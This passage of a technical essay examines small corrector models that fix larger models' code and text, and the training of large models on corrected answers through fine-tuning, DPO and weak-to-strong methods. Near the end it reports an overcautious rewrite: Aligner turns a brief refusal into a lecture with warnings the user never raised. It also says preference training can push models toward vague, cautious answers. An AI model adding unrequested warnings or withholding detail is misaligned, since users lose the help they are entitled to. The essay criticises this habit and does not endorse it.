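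Copying is a simpler explanation for the 94% than Samant's, which is that the model learned Java's grammar. Most of the faulty code came from real projects and was probably valid Java already, so a model could score well on syntax by returning its input unchanged. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the model copied, and requiring an exact match counts a different but equally good fix as a failure. Still, the result shows that the share of valid outputs is not a useful measure of repair when the input is already valid.

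The training data also made the task harder than it had to be. The dataset uses labels such as VAR_1 and VAR_2 in place of all names, which hides mistakes that the names would reveal, such as using the number of students where the number of courses belonged. The model's input also contained no error message and didn't mark where the bug was. Since most of the tokens in a fix are the same as in the faulty code, copying that code already gives a low training loss.

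Larger models can have trouble with such data too. Macháček, Grishina and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, trained six code models on up to 129,300 fixes from Java projects and tested them on three other collections of bugs. Updating all the weights made several of the models worse at repair than before, which the researchers attribute to overfitting and to differences between the training bugs and the test bugs. Training a small set of added parameters gave better results.

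SLMFix and Self-Edit reduce that difference by training on programs that language models wrote. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate corrector for each upstream model, because they found that small models make more syntax errors, while GPT-3's programs more often run normally.

### A repair model in a commercial product

The web-hosting company Vercel uses a small repair model in v0, which builds websites from written descriptions. Vercel's *v0-1.0-md* describes a pipeline in which software retrieves documentation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes the code, and the repair model, vercel-autofixer-01, corrects errors before the user sees the result. A later version uses Sonnet 4.

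Vercel's *v0 composite model family* compares the repair model with small general-purpose models. The last column shows how long each model would take to write a 10,000-character file at the given speed.

| Repair model | Error-free outputs | Characters per second | Time for 10,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| vercel-autofixer-01 | 86.1% | 8,130 | 1.2 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.6% | 559 | 18 seconds |
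| GPT-4o mini | 83.3% | 239 | 42 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.3% | 374 | 27 seconds |

Gemini left fewer errors, so the advantage of the custom model is speed. A user might accept a one-second wait at the end of a job but not an 18-second wait.

The model is fast partly because a repaired file is mostly a copy. Fireworks, which worked with Vercel to run the model, explains that a very simple program first guesses the next several tokens from short sequences of earlier ones. The language model then checks the guesses and keeps those that match its own predictions, which is much faster than writing each token separately. The guesses fail mainly where the corrector makes a change. Prose correctors such as Aligner could use the same technique, but it would help less when they rewrite most of the draft.

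Ordinary software with fixed rules can make some repairs without a language model. *How we made v0 an effective coding agent* (Leiter, 2026) describes combining such rules with model-driven repair, with some of the repairs running while the upstream model is still writing. Fixed rules suit errors that always have the same solution, and they can't unexpectedly delete large parts of the program.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. Leiter, a software engineer at Vercel, writes that the main goal is a website that works in v0's preview window instead of showing an error or a blank screen. That is a sensible first requirement, but a page can load without errors and still have a button that does nothing.

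### Logic errors, several files and unclear requests

The evidence for small repair models is much weaker for errors that require understanding what the program is for or replacing its whole algorithm. Zhang and colleagues broke down their main test results by problem difficulty for a 6-billion-parameter upstream model. Correction raised the share of introductory problems solved from 2.1% to 4.9%, but the share of competition problems solved stayed at 0.1%. They suggest that the drafts for the hardest problems were too poor to repair.

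Errors that involve several files are difficult to repair because the corrector may not have room to read all the relevant code. Self-Edit's corrector reads at most 1,024 tokens and SLMFix's at most 2,048. If a developer has renamed a function in one file, the validator may report an unknown name in another, and a corrector that reads only the second file has to guess the new name. It could also remove the error by deleting the call. SLMFix's tests avoid this problem because Fu and colleagues first made each playbook self-contained by replacing references to other files with the material they referred to.

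Sometimes the information isn't in any file. In the test-environment example, the request only mentions "modifying the hosts file", but the reference playbook adds a particular comment to `/etc/hosts_TEST`. Neither the upstream model nor the corrector could have known this. GPT-4o mini wrote these requests by summarising existing playbooks, and the summaries left out details that the similarity score then counted. Real users leave out details too, and a validator can't detect that a valid program differs from the one they had in mind. Olausson and colleagues similarly note that they tested self-contained tasks with a full set of checks, whereas real projects often have incomplete specifications and no test for each piece of code. A larger corrector wouldn't solve this problem, because the user has to supply the missing detail, in the request or as a test that the program must pass.

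## Training the large model on corrected answers

An attached corrector has to run on every answer. An operator who can change the upstream model's weights could instead run the corrector once over the upstream model's answers to a large set of questions, train the upstream model on the corrected answers, and then switch the corrector off. Users would then not have to wait for a second model.

### One correction, two kinds of training

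In the YouTube example, Alpaca-7B's draft advice to a parent is to take away their daughter's tablet privileges. Aligner changes the advice to having an honest conversation and offering a way to earn the privileges back.

The simplest use of this material is supervised fine-tuning. The developer discards the draft and trains Alpaca to answer the parent's message with the correction. This gives Alpaca no information about what was wrong with its first answer.

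The developer can also keep both answers as a preference pair, with the correction marked as better. In RLHF, the reward model can't infer from this pair alone why the correction is better. It could be because the correction acknowledges the parent's anger, advises against confiscation, or is just seven times as long.

DPO trains Alpaca on the pair directly. Its loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of each answer:

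$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_o)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ scales $r$, and Ji and colleagues list a value of 0.1 for their DPO baseline. Before training, both values of $r$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training makes the correction about 22,000 times more probable and the draft about 22,000 times less probable, $r$ becomes 1 for the correction and −1 for the draft, and the loss falls to 0.13.

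The loss also falls to 0.13 if the correction becomes about 150 times *less* probable and the draft becomes 72 billion times less probable, because the loss depends only on how the correction's probability changes relative to the draft's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO doesn't determine which of these outcomes the developer gets. In the second, Alpaca gives both answers less often, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared with others.

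### Keeping the pair close together

A model assigns fairly high probability to the wording of its own draft. If a corrector keeps most of that wording, the corrected answer is also close to what the model would write, and it differs from the draft mainly in the errors that were fixed. An answer that another model writes from scratch will also differ in length, layout and phrasing, and preference training can't easily separate these differences from the one that matters.

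D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a method called CLAIR on this idea. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a question, and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer with as few changes as possible. They made 32,000 pairs of original and revised answers this way and compared them with three other kinds of pair for the same questions. The table shows the average share of distinct tokens that the two answers in a pair have in common and the number of single-character edits between them.

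| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |
| Better of two answers from other models | The other one | 18.1% | 1,203 |

Revisions are much closer to the draft than GPT-4 Turbo's own answers are, but only slightly closer than a second answer from Llama. They differ from the draft by more than a thousand characters, so the edits are not minimal.

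The revised pairs still produced the best results. Together with a new training objective, they improved Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a difficult general benchmark, by 7.65% and closed 45% of its gap with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the revisions and the answers they were compared with, so its strength can't explain why the revisions worked better, although this is still a case of a strong model teaching a weaker one.

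A preferred answer can also be worse than what the model would normally write. Suppose the model's answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, and each pair contains an answer worth 8 and one worth 6. Making the 8s more probable would make the model worse, even though every preference is correct. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore offer two versions of their objective. One raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The other is for models that already write better answers than the preferred ones, and it lowers both probabilities, but the rejected answer's by more.

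Worse, correctors can produce reversed pairs, in which a right answer has been broken and the broken version is marked as preferred. If the large model is right 95% of the time, the earlier corrector, which fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones, would produce about three times as many reversed pairs as useful ones. Fine-tuning would train the model to imitate the broken answers, and DPO would also make the right ones less probable. A developer who has an answer key or test suite can remove these pairs before training, which is easier than detecting a bad correction while a user waits.

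### Three rounds with Alpaca2-7B

Developers often repeat preference training. After one round, the model's answers have changed, so the old preference pairs no longer resemble them and the reward model has to score unfamiliar text. Collecting new human preferences for each round is slow, but a corrector can produce new pairs from the current model's drafts.

Ji and colleagues tried this with Alpaca2-7B, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. They trained an Aligner on three rounds of human preference data, used it to correct the model's drafts, and then trained the model on the pairs of drafts and corrections. For comparison, they ran ordinary RLHF and DPO on the same three rounds of data. They conclude that safety and helpfulness both improve from round to round with Aligner's pairs, but not consistently with the ordinary methods.

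This is a promising use of a corrector, but the evidence is limited to points on a plot for one small model. The Aligner was also trained on all three rounds of preferences together, whereas ordinary RLHF and DPO were given one round at a time, so some of its advantage could come from having more data at the start. A fairer test would give RLHF and DPO the combined data too.

Alpaca2-7B had no safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve on both measures. In the first version of the paper, Ji and colleagues described a similar loop of correcting and fine-tuning and warned that one ability might improve at the expense of the other.

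Repeating the loop doesn't give the corrector new knowledge. If the large model learned to reproduce the corrected answers exactly, and the corrector's fix and break rates stayed the same, three rounds of training would move accuracy towards the break-even point, just as running the corrector three times would.

### The weak-to-strong results

Ji and colleagues also used small Aligners to train models of up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives each trained model's net win rate over the same model before this training, first on the BeaverTails questions and then on HarmfulQA.

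| Model and corrector | Training | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Aligner-7B | Fine-tuning | +8.4% | +53.5% | +19.6% | +73.9% | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Aligner-7B | RLHF | −41.7% | +51.4% | −36.1% | +73.9% | −38.9% | +62.6% |
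| Alpaca-7B, Aligner-7B | DPO | −48.2% | +45.6% | −54.4% | +68.6% | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B, Aligner-7B | Fine-tuning | +34.7% | +49.4% | +22.1% | +69.7% | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B, Aligner-7B | RLHF | +46.0% | +20.2% | −2.9% | +67.6% | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B, Aligner-7B | DPO | +1.3% | +57.3% | −20.4% | +79.6% | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B, Aligner-13B | Fine-tuning | +9.3% | +46.9% | +7.2% | +76.3% | +8.2% | +61.6% |

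Fine-tuning improved every score. The model in the last row is Alpaca2-70B, which had been trained to follow instructions but had no safety training. The abstract calls it "Llama2-70B", which is easy to confuse with Llama2-70B-Chat, a model that had already been through RLHF. The 61.6% gain therefore shows that a small corrector can help add safety training to a model that had none, but not that it could make a well-trained 70-billion-parameter model much safer.

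When Aligner-7B rewrote Alpaca-7B's answers, the average gains were 36.5% for helpfulness and 58.9% for harmlessness. When Alpaca-7B was fine-tuned on corrections instead, the gains were 14.0% and 63.7%. Fine-tuning therefore gave less than half the helpfulness gain but a slightly larger harmlessness gain. This makes sense if much of the harmlessness gain comes from declining harmful requests, which a model can learn as a general behavior, while a helpful correction depends more on the particular question.

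### Why did preference training reduce helpfulness?

RLHF and DPO made Alpaca-7B much less helpful. Ji and colleagues attribute this to conservative answers with little information. They suggest that training in two stages, first a reward model and then the language model, adds noise and loses information that direct fine-tuning would keep.

The table doesn't fit that explanation well. DPO has no separate reward model, yet it reduced helpfulness more than RLHF did for Alpaca-7B and also did worse than RLHF for Alpaca2-13B. RLHF beat fine-tuning on one helpfulness score, improving Alpaca2-13B by 46.0% on BeaverTails.

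Alpaca-7B had the largest losses even though it certainly trained on corrections of its own answers, so the problem can't be that the drafts came from the wrong model. It is less clear which model wrote the drafts for the larger models. The learning rate is also an unlikely cause. The final version lists the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for the fine-tuning and DPO baselines. If the weak-to-strong experiment also used these settings, the main difference between fine-tuning and DPO was the objective.

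A more likely explanation is that preference training exaggerates whatever most reliably separates corrections from drafts. With Alpaca's drafts, the corrections stand out by being more cautious. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the correction, including its useful details, and doesn't reward it for being more cautious than the correction. DPO's loss keeps falling as the correction becomes more probable relative to the draft, so the model's answers can become vaguer than the correction, even while the correction itself becomes less probable.

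Excess caution may not fully explain the drop in helpfulness. It should make answers safer, but Alpaca-7B was less harmless after DPO (57.1%) than after fine-tuning (63.7%). The answers may have become worse in general, but the published examples don't include any from these models. One test would be to repeat the DPO run with an extra term that keeps the correction's probability from falling. If helpfulness recovered, the cause would be the DPO objective rather than the corrections.

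### Whose drafts did the corrector read?

Ji and colleagues describe the method as correcting the strong model's own answers and then training the strong model on the results. The footnote to their table instead gives Alpaca-7B as the source of the drafts and Aligner-7B as the source of the corrections. The footnote is wrong about the corrections in the last row, which used Aligner-13B, but it may be right about the drafts.

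According to the main text, Alpaca2-70B trained on its own answers after a small model had edited them, but according to the footnote, the original answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model. If the footnote is right, Alpaca2-70B's own knowledge never entered the training data. The method's success would then in some ways be more surprising, since none of the models that produced the data was as capable as Alpaca2-70B. It might also explain why helpfulness rose by only 8.2%, because many of the corrected answers could have been worse than Alpaca2-70B's own. But the central idea, that a weak model can teach a strong one by editing its drafts, would be untested for the two larger models.

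In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which popularized the term, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak model label examples from scratch instead of correcting existing answers. They then trained a strong model on those labels. The tasks included text classification, chess puzzles and predicting which of two answers people prefer. The strong model usually did better than its weak supervisor, so it did more than copy the supervisor's mistakes.

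Correcting a draft takes a small model much less work than writing the answer from scratch. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model explains a tax rule correctly and then suggests a way to hide income. A 7-billion-parameter corrector could delete the suggestion and keep the explanation, though it might not have been able to write the explanation itself. The corrected answer then combines the large model's knowledge with the small model's judgement about what to remove. When the large model is trained on this answer, nearly all the new information comes from the deletion, because the large model wrote the rest.

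Ji and colleagues don't report how the trained student compares with its supervisor working alone, which was the central comparison for Burns and colleagues. Having a small Aligner answer the same questions without drafts would have provided this comparison.

Some of what Alpaca2-70B learns from Aligner-13B comes from the stronger teachers that produced Aligner's training data. Fine-tuning Alpaca2-70B directly on the original 50,000 corrections could show what the corrector itself contributes. If that worked equally well, the corrector would mainly be a way to extend those corrections to new questions, which is useful but isn't a weak model supervising a strong one.

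### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues give better evidence that weak supervision can improve a stronger model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Across 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model that started from the same base but learned from much stronger supervisors, including GPT-4o.

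Their explanation is that the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta. The better answer can be worse than what the model would write itself, as long as it improves on the other answer in a way that is useful to the model. Training a model to imitate weak answers can harm it even when preference training on the same answers helps.

By contrast, Ji and colleagues found that imitation helped and preference training often did harm. The two results are compatible. Alpaca's corrected answers were better than its drafts, so imitating them was safe, but they may have differed from the drafts mainly in being more cautious. The answers of a 3-billion- and a 1.5-billion-parameter model probably differ in more ways, including knowledge, reasoning and clarity. This suggests that when a corrector works on a much stronger model, its edits should be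 checked for what they have in common before they are used as preferences.

### A model that revises its own training data

Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with prompts from Constitutional AI, a method that needs no separate corrector. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a helpful model revise its own answers to requests designed to produce harmful replies, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. They also trained it on ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful, a precaution that might have reduced Alpaca-7B's losses.

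No stronger model wrote these revisions, although people wrote the principles and the helpful model had been trained on human preferences. The later reinforcement learning stage also used preference pairs, but each pair was two new answers rather than a draft and its revision.

### Training on the mistake as well as the repair

Fine-tuning on corrections usually discards the drafts. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced LEMA, a method that keeps them. Several models, from LLaMA-2 to GPT-4, produced wrong solutions to mathematics and common-sense questions. GPT-4 then identified the wrong step, explained the mistake and completed the solution correctly. One example in GPT-4's prompt involves a man selling films that cost $2,000 to create, where the wrong solution leaves that cost out of his profit. The example correction names the step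 where the cost should have appeared and continues from there.

The student model trained on these corrections and on ordinary worked solutions. For each correction, it received the question and the wrong solution and learned to write the diagnosis and the repair, which is the corrector's job. In the tests, however, it answered new questions and made no corrections.

Adding the corrections improved all five student models on all five tests, by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. LLaMA-2-70B rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K. But the extra examples might have helped only because they included more correct solutions. To test this, An and colleagues trained models on the corrected solutions without the mistakes. With equal numbers of examples, four of the five models did better when trained on both the mistakes and their corrections.

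They also matched the amount of training text on GSM8K by giving the comparison model more worked solutions from GPT-4.

| Student model | Worked solutions only | Solutions and corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Each difference is about 20 questions out of 1,319, which chance could produce in a single comparison. Each score also comes from the best of 20 saved versions of the model, selected by test results. A small benefit is still plausible because the differences are in the same direction across models.

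In An and colleagues' main results, LLaMA-2-70B gained an average of 1.5 points over the five tests, while LLaMA-2-13B gained 2.4. This gives little support to their suggestion that stronger models learn more from mistakes.

LEMA also gives an idea of how many flawed corrections to expect even from a strong teacher. When the researchers checked 50 of GPT-4's corrections by hand, they rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. A poor correction either missed the wrong step or gave an unreasonable explanation. Checking final answers wouldn't remove all of the poor corrections.

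### Habits that the large model inherits

A model trained on corrections learns the corrector's style along with its improvements. Length is the easiest part of that style to measure. Aligner increases the average length of GPT-4's answers from 80 to 128, but it shortens Llama2-70B-Chat's. Training on these corrections would make GPT-4 wordier and Llama2-70B-Chat more concise, whether or not their users wanted that. RLHF could exaggerate the change if the reward model learned to use length as a sign of quality.

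The large model can learn the corrector's caution in the same way. When a user asks for legitimate brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, GPT-4 replies, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Aligner-13B rewrites this as a paragraph that warns against sex with minors and people who don't consent, neither of which the user mentioned, and suggests joining a community group. Fine-tuning on this correction would teach a model to lecture when it refuses. Using the two answers as a preference pair would also teach it that a short refusal is the worse choice. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues trained too long with AI feedback, their models became harsh or added the same reassuring phrases to most answers.

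Even careful revisions carry some of the teacher's style. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Llama contradicts itself about how many of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris, giving two in one place and three in another. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the count but adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on thousands of such revisions might learn to count more carefully, or it might learn the promotional style.

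Random errors by the corrector do less damage than consistent ones. If it occasionally gets a date wrong, most of its other examples will have correct dates, and the large model may not learn the mistake. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, the strong models avoided some of their weak supervisors' errors in this way. But when a corrector always removes dosage information from medical answers, every relevant example shows the omission, and the large model will probably learn to omit it too.

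A developer can look for these habits by comparing average answer length, refusal rates and accuracy before and after training, on questions that the original model already answered well. They should also keep the original weights. An operator can switch off an attached corrector, but the only sure way to remove its habits from a trained model is to restore those weights.
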